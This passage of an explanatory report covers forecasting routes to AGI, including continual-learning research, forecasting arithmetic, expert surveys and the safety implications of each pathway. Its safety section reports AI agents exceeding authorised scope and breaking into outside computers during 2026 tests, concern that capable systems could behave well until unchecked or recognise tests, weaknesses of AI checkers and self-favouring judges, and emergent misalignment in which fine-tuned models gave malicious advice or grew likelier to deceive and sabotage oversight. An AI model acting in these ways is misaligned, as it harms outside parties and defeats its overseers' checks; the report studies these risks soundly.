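### Nested Learning and models that edit themselves

Google researchers proposed a more basic change in November 2025. In a standard language model, the context changes with every token, while the weights stay fixed after training. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats a model as a set of learning problems nested inside one another, each with its own flow of information. This allows for intermediate rates of change, so some parts of the network can adapt quickly and others slowly. The researchers' trial design, HOPE, combines memories that update at different speeds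 with a component that learns to modify itself. They describe its results on continual learning and other tests as promising, but the design is too early to support a stronger conclusion.

A follow-up, *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), adds a way to move knowledge from the fast-changing parts of a model to the slow-changing ones. The model takes in new material during a "wake" phase. During "sleep", it trains a larger version of itself, with more parameters switched on, to reproduce what the smaller version learned. The extra parameters provide room for this knowledge, so the transfer overwrites less of what the model already knew.

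In November 2026 another group had a model edit its own weights directly, without ordinary training. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised the model's accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But in five of eight reported sessions the model withdrew its edit, and smaller versions either changed nothing or broke themselves. Each session also started from the original weights, so the gains never accumulated. This makes it a form of learning, but not yet continual learning. Nobody had reported an independent replication by late November.

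By the three checks, continual learning is a more serious obstacle than new games. Models have struggled with it for several generations (GPT-5 still scored zero for storing long-term memories in Hendrycks and colleagues' list of abilities) and in very different kinds of work. Workarounds help with facts and with a single long task, but much less with carrying lessons from one task to the next.

An evaluator could measure this directly. She would put one copy of an agent through 200 jobs in a company's accounts department, then compare it with a fresh copy on new jobs of the same kind and on unrelated work:

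gain = experienced copy's score − fresh copy's score, on new accounts jobs  
forgetting = fresh copy's score − experienced copy's score, on unrelated work

If the copies scored 75% and 60% on the accounts and 64% and 70% on legal questions, the gain would be 15 points and the forgetting 6. She could give a new employee the same 200 jobs to measure a normal gain. She should also run the agent once with notes alone and once with changes to its weights. If the agent improved as much as the new employee using notes alone, continual learning through weight changes would no longer look necessary for that job.

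### Who thinks a further idea is necessary

Several researchers expect that general AI will need something new, but they disagree about what. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since at least 2022 for world models, which learn to predict the consequences of actions, largely from video and other sensory data. Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that language models imitate people instead of learning continually from their own experience. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel the same year that models generalise far worse than people do and that the field needs new research ideas. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that one or two more breakthroughs may be necessary and mentioned memory, continual learning and long-term planning.

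By contrast, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 interview that language models could transform the economy even if nobody solved continual learning, partly because their contexts can keep getting longer. This is a weaker claim than saying present methods will reach AGI. An AI can be very useful without matching people across all cognitive tasks, so Amodei and Sutton could both be right.

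These statements predate Astra. Astra built accurate models of unfamiliar games, which counts against the view that a language model can't represent how an environment works, although LeCun is mainly concerned with the physical world, and the games are tiny and predictable. Its efficient play also counts somewhat against Sutskever's claim, while the Witness results for Opus 5 support it. Asawa and colleagues' findings fit Sutton's view best. Hassabis's position is the hardest to test because he names several gaps without committing to any of them.

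Chollet's case shows how ambiguous "a new idea" can be. According to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, he told a podcast that language models were a dead end and that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years. He was right if he meant that larger models and more training data would not solve his puzzles. But if he meant that the companies building language models were taking the wrong approach, their reasoning models are strong evidence against him, since developers made them by adding a step to language models. A missing idea doesn't imply a long wait, so a forecaster should estimate separately whether one is missing and how long it would take to find.

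### When one obstacle falls and another takes its place

Critics of AI have named static puzzles, harder static puzzles, and interactive games as challenges for models, and models have overcome each in turn. ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) for its next tests. To an enthusiast, this looks like unfairly changing the standard each time models meet it.

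ARC Prize has a good defence. Its founders wrote at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that the gap between AI and people is "definitionally a moving target" and that a perfect score would not prove AGI. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation also announced in advance what the games would add to the earlier puzzles, including exploration, planning and memory. Each test covered part of the problem, and a critic who says so beforehand hasn't changed the criterion when a model passes.

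The defence gets weaker if most people can't meet the new challenge either. All three ARC-AGI tests were easy enough for ordinary members of the public. But few people ever invent anything important, and under the Council's definition a machine only has to match a person. An AI that failed a test of open-ended innovation could still be general by that standard, so refusing to call it general because it failed really would move the criterion.

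Continual learning isn't open to the same suspicion, because researchers described catastrophic forgetting decades before ARC-AGI existed, and ordinary employees get better at their jobs with experience. An official who wants to hold critics to their word should ask them for a complete list of the abilities they think are missing, and for their estimate of when AGI would arrive if a model gained all of them. If the list gets shorter as models improve, the critics have been describing parts of one problem, but if it stays the same length despite those improvements, she should stop using it to judge how near AGI is.

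## How to turn the three pathways into a timeline

Each pathway suits a different kind of forecast. A forecaster can extend a trend for broadening narrow systems, count the remaining steps for unifying methods, and estimate the yearly chance of a breakthrough on a specific challenge. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to judge whether reaching a milestone would amount to AGI and how far progress on one pathway would advance the others. With the illustrative numbers below, the chance of AGI within ten years could be anywhere from 1.5% to 68.5%, depending only on how an official combines the same three estimates.

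### Broadening: extending a trend

The time horizon is the most convenient trend to extend, although it covers mostly technical computer work. In spring 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at a 50% success rate. Suppose an official wants to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The number of doublings needed is:

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4

If the horizon doubles every four months, it would take about 14 months to grow to a month, reaching that length around the middle of 2027. If it doubles every seven months, close to the average since 2019, it would take 24 months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead).

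The required success rate matters about as much as the speed. The 80% horizon is typically a fifth of the 50% horizon, so the official would start from about 3 hours instead of 16. She would then need 5.7 doublings, which take 23 months at the faster rate and 40 at the slower one.

A month-long horizon is not AGI, and extending the line further doesn't solve this problem. Even at seven months per doubling, ten more years would bring the horizon to 2.3 million hours, or more than 1,000 years of one person's work. If the trend lasted that long, it would pass any threshold she could reasonably choose. Her doubts should therefore be about whether the trend will last, and whether a system with a very long horizon on technical tasks would also have the range that AGI requires. She can estimate the two separately:

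P(AGI by broadening) = P(horizon passes the threshold) × P(system is general, if it does) = 0.9 × 0.55 ≈ 50%

More data on doubling times would help only with the 0.9. She needs results on messy tasks and on many kinds of work for the 0.55.

### Unification: counting steps

Unification has no natural scale like hours, so the forecaster has to count steps. Suppose the official thinks two remain. First, one trained model has to match the best specialists at controlling robots, and then one has to match them in every other domain. Suppose also that the field completes a step every four years on average, at unpredictable times. The average wait for both is eight years. In ten years she expects 10 / 4 = 2.5 steps, and the chance of at least two is:

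P = 1 − e^(−2.5) × (1 + 2.5) ≈ 71%

The answer changes a lot with her assumptions.

| Steps remaining | Chance within ten years, one step every 4 years | Chance within ten years, one step every 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 71% |
| 2 | 71% | 36% |
| 3 | 46% | 13% |

The formula also assumes that researchers can't start the second step until they finish the first. If they could work on both at once, and each took four years on average, the chance of finishing both within ten years would rise to 84%.

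Looking only at past successes can make a forecaster overestimate the rate of progress. Deep learning and then transformers seem like obvious steps now, but a forecaster in 2010 would probably have listed others, some of which led nowhere. The number of steps is also uncertain, because solving one problem can reveal another.

Finishing the steps wouldn't guarantee AGI either. If the official thinks a fully unified system has a 42% chance of being general, her estimate for this pathway is 0.71 × 0.42, or about 30%.

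### A single breakthrough: a hazard rate

Forecasters can estimate a breakthrough's hazard rate without knowing how far away it is or how many steps it needs. The hazard rate is the chance of success in the next year, given that nobody has succeeded yet. Davidson (2021) developed the best-known version of this approach for AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

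Davidson started with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. After n years without success, the rule gives a 1 / (n + 2) chance of success in the next year. Davidson counted 64 failed years between the field's founding in 1956 and 2020, which gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the rule would also have given the founders a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten, which is absurd for an ambitious research project.

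His remedy was to choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year, instead of accepting Laplace's 50%. If that chance is 1/N, the estimate after n failures falls to 1 / (N + n), and the chance of success within the next m years is:

P = m / (N + n + m − 1)

If nobody builds AGI by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failed years, and the formula gives these chances for the following ten years.

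| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI from 2027 to 2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 0.3% |

Davidson favoured values from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and thought anything above 1/50 or below 1/3000 would be difficult to justify. The answer varies by a factor of six within his preferred range. Seventy years without AGI do little to narrow that spread, because someone who expected AGI to take centuries wouldn't be surprised that it hasn't arrived after decades. A very low forecast therefore has to depend mainly on a belief about how hard AGI looked at the outset.

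To choose the initial estimate, Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious projects. He listed 11 technologies that scientific fields had deliberately tried to build, with a median completion time of 75 years, but he considered all such comparisons weak evidence. The forecaster also chooses how much each failure lowers the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the example of an initial estimate of 1/100. After 100 failures, it falls to 1/200 with Davidson's usual setting, but only to 1/110 if the forecaster is ten times as confident in the initial estimate.

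Calendar years may be the wrong measure for a timeline, since far more people and computing power go into AI each year now than in the 1960s. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted growth in research effort, and 15% when he counted growth in computing power. His overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

A reader of Epoch AI's explainer, *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, objected on LessWrong that a "first trial" is not a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability, so the method is "useless". The first point is fair, because nobody made a distinct attempt at AGI in 1957. Davidson replies that the trials need not be real, since the formula is just a way to spread belief over possible dates. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These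 gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with his main model to within a factor of two, because they made no assumption about how many steps were already complete.

A more serious limitation is that the method, by design, excludes how capable AI has become. It would produce the same estimate in 2026 whether the best system could write software or only play draughts, so the estimate is a reasonable starting point but a poor final one.

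Davidson's figures are for AGI by any route. The official has to choose a new starting date and first-trial probability for a single breakthrough. Researchers described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, so for continual learning she might count 37 failed years. With a first-trial probability of 1/50, the chance of a solution within ten years is 10 / (50 + 37 + 9), or about 10%. This is probably too low if progress depends more on growing research effort than on time.

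### Sudden jumps

Extending a trend works badly if technology often advances in sudden jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), from the forecasting research group AI Impacts, reports ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts was looking for dramatic cases, so its count doesn't show how likely a jump is in any given technology.

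Experts can miss a jump even when it is close. Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, recalls that Rémi Coulom predicted superhuman play at the board game Go would take about ten years. DeepMind's AlphaGo achieved it two years later. Herbert Simon made the opposite mistake about chess, expecting progress too soon. But large gains don't always need a breakthrough. Irpan notes that ten improvements of 1.26x each multiply to a tenfold gain, and ten specialists may find those more easily than one person finds a tenfold idea.

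A jump on one test may also be weak evidence of progress in AI generally. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, but house-cleaning robots did not improve nearly as fast. Before abandoning a trend, the official should check whether unrelated measures have jumped too.

### Combining the three estimates

The official now has ten-year chances of 50% for broadening, 30% for unification and 10% for a breakthrough, if she assumes for now that the breakthrough would lead to AGI. Suppose any one of them would be enough. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

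1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 68.5%

If the three pathways overlap fully, unification and the breakthrough succeed only when broadening also succeeds. The probability that at least one pathway succeeds is then 50%, the same as for broadening alone.

If AGI needs all three pathways, the 50% has to mean the chance that broadening has gone far enough to do its part, not the chance that it produces AGI alone. The meanings of the 30% and 10% change in the same way. If the pathways succeed independently, the chance of AGI is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.5%. If they overlap fully, the chance is 10%, because the other two always succeed when the least likely one does.

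The past decade makes it hard to treat the three pathways as independent. When developers began pretraining a single transformer on broad data, they advanced all three at once. One system could do more kinds of work, one design replaced several, and new tasks needed fewer examples. All three pathways will probably benefit if this approach keeps working, and may slow down together if it stalls.

She can represent this shared cause with two kinds of world. In half of them, current methods keep working, and the three pathways' chances of success are 85%, 50% and 15%. In the other half, the methods stall, and the chances are 15%, 10% and 5%. The averages are still 50%, 30% and 10%. If the pathways are independent within each kind of world, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94% in the first and 27% in the second, which averages to 60%.

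| | Independent | Shared cause | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one is enough | 68.5% | 60% | 50% |
| AGI needs all three | 1.5% | 3.2% | 10% |

Overlap lowers the answer in the top row and raises it in the bottom row, so an official must decide which row applies before correcting for overlap.

Neither row fits very well. The Council defines AGI by the range of cognitive tasks a system can do, so a system that has broadened far enough is AGI even if it uses a dozen methods, and requiring all three pathways would wrongly exclude it. But completing any one pathway isn't necessarily enough, because a system could learn continually, or use one method for everything, and still be worse than people at most tasks. Broadening is better understood as the result, and the other two pathways as things that make it more likely.

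This suggests estimating AGI directly, with and without the breakthrough. If continual learning has a 10% chance of a solution within ten years, and the official thinks AGI is 90% likely in that period with it and 45% likely without it, then:

P(AGI) = (0.1 × 0.9) + (0.9 × 0.45) ≈ 50%

People who agree about every trend and research result can still reach very different totals if they disagree about whether continual learning is necessary. Someone who considers it indispensable would replace the 45% with zero, which lowers the total to 9%, while someone who considers it irrelevant would use 90% in both cases and get a total of 90%.

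### What surveys and forecasts add

The best-known evidence on how far current methods can go is a survey by AAAI, the main scientific society for AI research. The final report of its presidential panel (AAAI, 2025) states that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question covered all current approaches, not just language models, and was only about scaling them up, so the result doesn't show that most researchers think language models can't become AGI, as people often claim. The question also set no date. A researcher who expected one new idea in 2028 and AGI in 2030 could have answered "very unlikely".

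Of the survey's 475 respondents, about two-thirds worked mainly in academia, 19% were in corporate research, and around a fifth were students. They could choose their topics, and only 31% answered the questions on robots and other physical AI, so the 76% figure probably describes fewer than 475 people. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the panel's researchers saw weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning and memory for past events.

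Another survey result is relevant to unification. Slightly over half of the respondents answered the questions on reasoning, and 62% of those thought that human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques. If they are right, a neural network alone won't be enough. But AAAI published the survey in March 2025, four months before Gemini Deep Think won its Olympiad gold medal without a formal language, so some respondents may have changed their minds.

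The official should use the 76% mainly as a reason to lower her own 45% estimate of the chance of AGI without a breakthrough. She shouldn't lower it to 24%, though, because the share of people who hold an opinion isn't the probability that the opinion is true.

The National Science and Technology Council recommended repeating such surveys often enough to measure changes in opinion, and running forecasting tournaments that reward accuracy. Both now exist. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Metaculus has collected forecasts from about 1,800 people on "weakly general" AI and about 1,900 on the first general AI system.

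| Source | What counts as AGI | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes several tests, including a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI: one system passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |
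| Davidson, 2021 | Virtually any cognitive task, as well as any human and for no more money | 8% by 2036, 20% by 2100 |
| Irpan, 2020 | At least 95% of economically valuable work | 50% by 2045 |

The two Metaculus forecasts are from the same day, but their dates are four years apart, so the difference in definitions must account for most of the gap. The model car task also requires physical skill, which the Council's definition doesn't. The institute's standard requires much better performance than the Council's, since a machine could match an ordinary person at every cognitive task and still be worse than a top accountant at accounting.

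The institute's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Half of that is 40%, so the panel's forecast implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the median date would be later without the assumption. However, the institute has reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

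Davidson puts the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2100 at 20%, far below the panel's 80%, mainly because his method leaves out evidence about what AI can already do. The difference shows roughly how much that evidence has changed opinion.

### How one researcher revised his forecast

Irpan, a machine-learning researcher interested in robotics, compared his forecast from 2015 with a new one in 2020 and explained what had changed.

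| Chance of AGI | 2015 forecast | 2020 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2045 | by 2035 |
| 50% | by 2050 | by 2045 |
| 90% | by 2070 | by 2070 |

His reasons fit the three pathways fairly well. On broadening, he was surprised by how many kinds of task GPT-3 could do from a text prompt. On unification, he saw researchers settling on a few methods that improve with more computing power, and noted that OpenAI had used large transformers for music and images as well as text. These weren't the best systems for music or images, but he thought it mattered more that one design did well enough on such different data. He also raised his guess for computing power's share of progress towards AGI from 50% to 65%, which made his forecast earlier because hardware improves faster than the research community grows.

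Transfer learning had advanced more slowly than Irpan expected, which was a reason to push his AGI dates later. A forecaster who treated transfer as the only route would have done that. Irpan moved his dates earlier, but by only a few years, and cited transfer as one reason for not moving them further.

Unsupervised learning, or learning from unlabelled data, had improved much faster than he expected, and he counted it separately from transfer. Yet GPT-3's unsupervised training was useful mainly because it helped with other tasks, which is a form of transfer. His two entries partly describe the same development, so even a careful forecaster can find it hard to sort evidence by pathway.

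Irpan admits he chose the exact years by gut feeling, but his method of checking them is more useful. He assumed AGI would arrive soon, listed what would have to be true, and considered how plausible each item was. Learning from text, images and sound together would have to work, new abilities would have to keep appearing as models grew, and paying customers would have to fund the hardware. He thought it unlikely that everything would go right. Models that combine text, images and sound have since worked well, so an official repeating the exercise could cross off at least one item.

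### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Nobody can yet score the Council's main forecast, that AGI was very unlikely within 20 years, because the period ends in October 2036. Its other forecasts are still open too, since the earliest date it mentioned, 2030, is four years away. No system has yet reached AGI by the Council's definition, as we would expect from all of these forecasts.

The Council also correctly expected machines to match and exceed people at more and more tasks, but almost anyone would have predicted this in 2016. Its warning that progress might become harder to monitor if competition made companies more secretive was more useful. Outsiders now often can't find out what data a model was trained on or how many components it has.

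Ten years without AGI should lower the forecast slightly if nothing else has changed. Suppose "very unlikely" meant a 10% chance, spread evenly over the 20 years. The first ten years have passed without AGI, so the chance for the remaining ten is 5 in 95, or about 5%. But all three pathways have advanced a great deal since 2016. If an official thinks this progress is ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't, they should raise the 5% to about 34%.

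A low forecast can also be right about the outcome for poor reasons. According to a review the Council cited, most of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012 put AGI no more than 20 years away, so someone who knew nothing about AI could have done well in 2016 by betting against such predictions.

The Council's forecast will be hard to score even in 2036 because it uses the phrase "very unlikely" instead of a probability. One common scoring method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if AGI has not arrived and 0.81 if it has, while a forecast of 2% scores 0.0004 or 0.96. Either probability could count as "very unlikely", so the official should write down a number, a date and a definition.

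## What each pathway implies for safety

Broadening probably gives the most warning, because a system that takes on one kind of work at a time can fail in small ways first. A breakthrough gives the least, and it may also defeat safeguards built for earlier systems. Unification could let one safety method protect many products, but one fault could then affect them all. These links are inferences, because nobody can yet compare the safety of general AI that arrived by different routes. The studies below tested narrower claims.

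### Broadening and small failures

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that general AI could arrive as "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of services instead of a single agent with its own goals. One service might translate documents, another might design machines, and others would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover any task. People would set the goals and could check each service separately. In the Council's version of broadening, by contrast, a single system covers the tasks.

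Drexler's argument about errors applies to both versions. A thousand self-driving cars that pool their experience gather it a thousand times as fast as one. If the developer promptly corrects each new error across a fleet of N cars, the chance that a given car will meet that error is at most 1/N. The same applies to requests for help. Suppose housecleaning involves 500 situations in which a robot needs a person's advice the first time. A robot that learned alone would ask 500 times, but in a fleet of 10,000 that shared every answer, the average robot would ask 0.05 times.

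This works well for errors such as broken plates, but it doesn't help if the first error is catastrophic or goes unnoticed. A faulty update could also reach all 10,000 robots at once.

Drexler recognized that people could use AI services to do deliberate harm or build dangerous agents, and that interacting services might start to behave like an agent nobody intended. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his abstract model fitted current AI quite well, although language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. The fit seems weaker on safety, because companies now use one general AI model for many jobs, often with access to many tools, which makes it harder to confine an error to one service.

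Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more trust in institutions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a better AI method affects society only after companies turn it into products and people change how they work, a process that took decades with electricity. They add that a system has to work well in less critical tasks before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important.

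One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples shows how this process can fail. Epic's software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors often did because they had already diagnosed sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the software to explain why people adopt complex AI slowly in safety-critical work, but hospitals had adopted this product after a test that did not resemble real use.

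Testing AI systems can itself be dangerous, as some tests in 2026 showed. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authorised scope, and in some of these the agents broke into outside organisations' computers during security evaluations. The incidents also support part of the case for gradual learning, because people noticed the failures, and both companies published accounts of them and paused some work to strengthen controls.

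When developers broaden a narrow system, the best precaution is to extend its permissions more slowly than its abilities grow. A company could let an agent draft payments, then make small ones, and later large ones, requiring a set number of error-free runs before each step. A hundred error-free payments would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 error-free payments.

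These figures assume that later payments resemble earlier ones and that the agent behaves the same way when nobody is checking. Some researchers fear that a very capable system could behave well until it had enough power to stop doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect it. Their view is plausible for current models, but a long record of good behaviour would be weaker evidence for a system that could recognise tests.

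### Losing influence without an obvious failure

People can't learn from small failures about a harm that doesn't look like failure. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work. Consumers buy coffee with money they have mainly because they can do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and for more than a century about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour.

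If AI can do work better and more cheaply than people, firms that keep people in charge may lose to firms that don't. A government that gets most of its taxes from AI profits will have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence the laws and public opinion that might restrain them. Aligning each AI with its designer's intentions would not be enough to prevent this, since it could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

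People might get richer for much of this time. Suppose an economy grows from $100 billion to $400 billion while labour's share falls from 60% to 30%. Total wages double, from $60 billion to $120 billion, but workers still lose relative to the rest of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, the more extreme case, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities.

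*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress alongside a gradual loss of human influence. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to adapt, arguing that when automated work becomes cheap, people move on to tasks that machines can't yet do. This has happened after earlier inventions, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI may be different because earlier machines took over narrow tasks. An AGI could do the new cognitive tasks too, so the precedent gets weaker as AI systems become broader.

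Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) suggests that much of the work would have to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can meet their needs. An official could at least track labour's share of income and the share of important decisions that a person can still overturn, neither of which would appear in accident reports.

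### Unification and shared faults

If developers use one kind of model for legal advice, medicine and robot control, a safety method that works for one of these uses may also work for the others. But products from different companies may also fail on the same cases. Fishman and Hancox-Li list having fewer models across more domains as one of the ethical risks of unification.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. For pairs of models from two public leaderboards, they looked at the multiple-choice questions that both models had answered incorrectly.

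| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Pairs' average agreement when both were wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance figures assume that models pick at random among the wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than that. More worryingly, accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

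They also had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the models' agreement was not all error. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejected could not rely on being accepted by another.

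The same problem affects developers who use one AI to check another. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of dangerous outputs. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of dangerous outputs get past both, but that rises to 5% if the second checker misses half of what the first one misses.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether AI judges favour models like themselves. They used a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, because two very accurate models will agree on most questions anyway:

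similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on about 81% of questions. If they agree on 90%, that is 9 points above the expected rate out of a possible 19, so their similarity is 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47. The full version of the measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each possible answer.

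Nine judges marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without an answer key. They tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Part of this reflected real ability, but after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Qwen model had scored only 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

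Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. This only partly confirms Kim and colleagues' result, because both groups used data from the Hugging Face leaderboard. Goel and colleagues measured similarity with multiple-choice questions and acknowledge that they did not establish what caused the bias. Models that make the same mistakes on these questions may not overlook the same dangerous act, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

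Unification can give false reassurance because several AI checkers may agree and all be wrong. A developer should measure how much a model's mistakes overlap with its checker's on cases with known answers. Keeping a different kind of check, such as a person or a program with fixed rules, also helps. Switching to another network design may not be enough, since Goel and colleagues found early signs that using Mamba instead of a transformer did not make mistakes much more diverse.

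### A sudden breakthrough

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, argues in his 2025 essays "Foom & Doom" that AGI will probably come from a new method, not language models. He thinks a small team could go from unimpressive results to superintelligence with very little further research and without enormous computing power. If he is right, milestones based on language models would give almost no warning.

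Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on AGI safety assumes approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities won't jump far ahead while inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. If so, developers can test safeguards on each system before they build a somewhat stronger one. They may not have much time to do this, because the assumption relates capabilities to inputs rather than to time. If AI made research ten times faster, a year's progress would take about five weeks and could still count as continuous.

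The steady gains on many tests fit DeepMind's assumption fairly well, despite the rapid rise on ARC-AGI-3 and some sudden jumps in the history of other technologies. But Byrnes's claim concerns a method that nobody has found, so smooth progress in language models is weak evidence against it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that methods could improve suddenly, but argue that the economic effects would not be sudden because products and adoption take time. Their argument is less reassuring about accidents, since some of the 2026 incidents happened during testing.

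A breakthrough could make a safeguard obsolete. Developers can now test a model and then release many copies with the same weights. If continual learning kept changing each copy's weights after release, the test results would soon be out of date, and a company with 1,000 agents might have 1,000 different models to check. Developers can also look for warning signs in the written reasoning of some current models, but they could not do this with a model that did not reason in words.

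Developers can best prepare by writing down what each safeguard assumes about the AI. When a new method breaks an assumption, they should stop relying on that safeguard until new tests show that it still works. Defences that don't depend on the method are useful in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, which email filters and browser warnings can block whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

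### When bad behaviour transfers

Training on one task can also spread bad behaviour to others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment in which Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the apparent purpose of the code mattered more than the code itself.

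According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the 2026 journal version reports misaligned answers in about 20% of GPT-4o's responses and about 50% of the newer GPT-4.1's. The newer model's greater capability evidently did not prevent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), from OpenAI, reports the same effect after training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and reviewers are less likely to catch it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers also caused broad misalignment. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not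 become broadly misaligned, but they became more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into features that people can try to interpret. Of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active and turned each one up to test its effect. A feature linked to toxic characters had the strongest effect. Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the bad behaviour in the fine-tuned models. Pretraining had probably taught the model to represent many kinds of character, and the bad examples made a harmful one more active.

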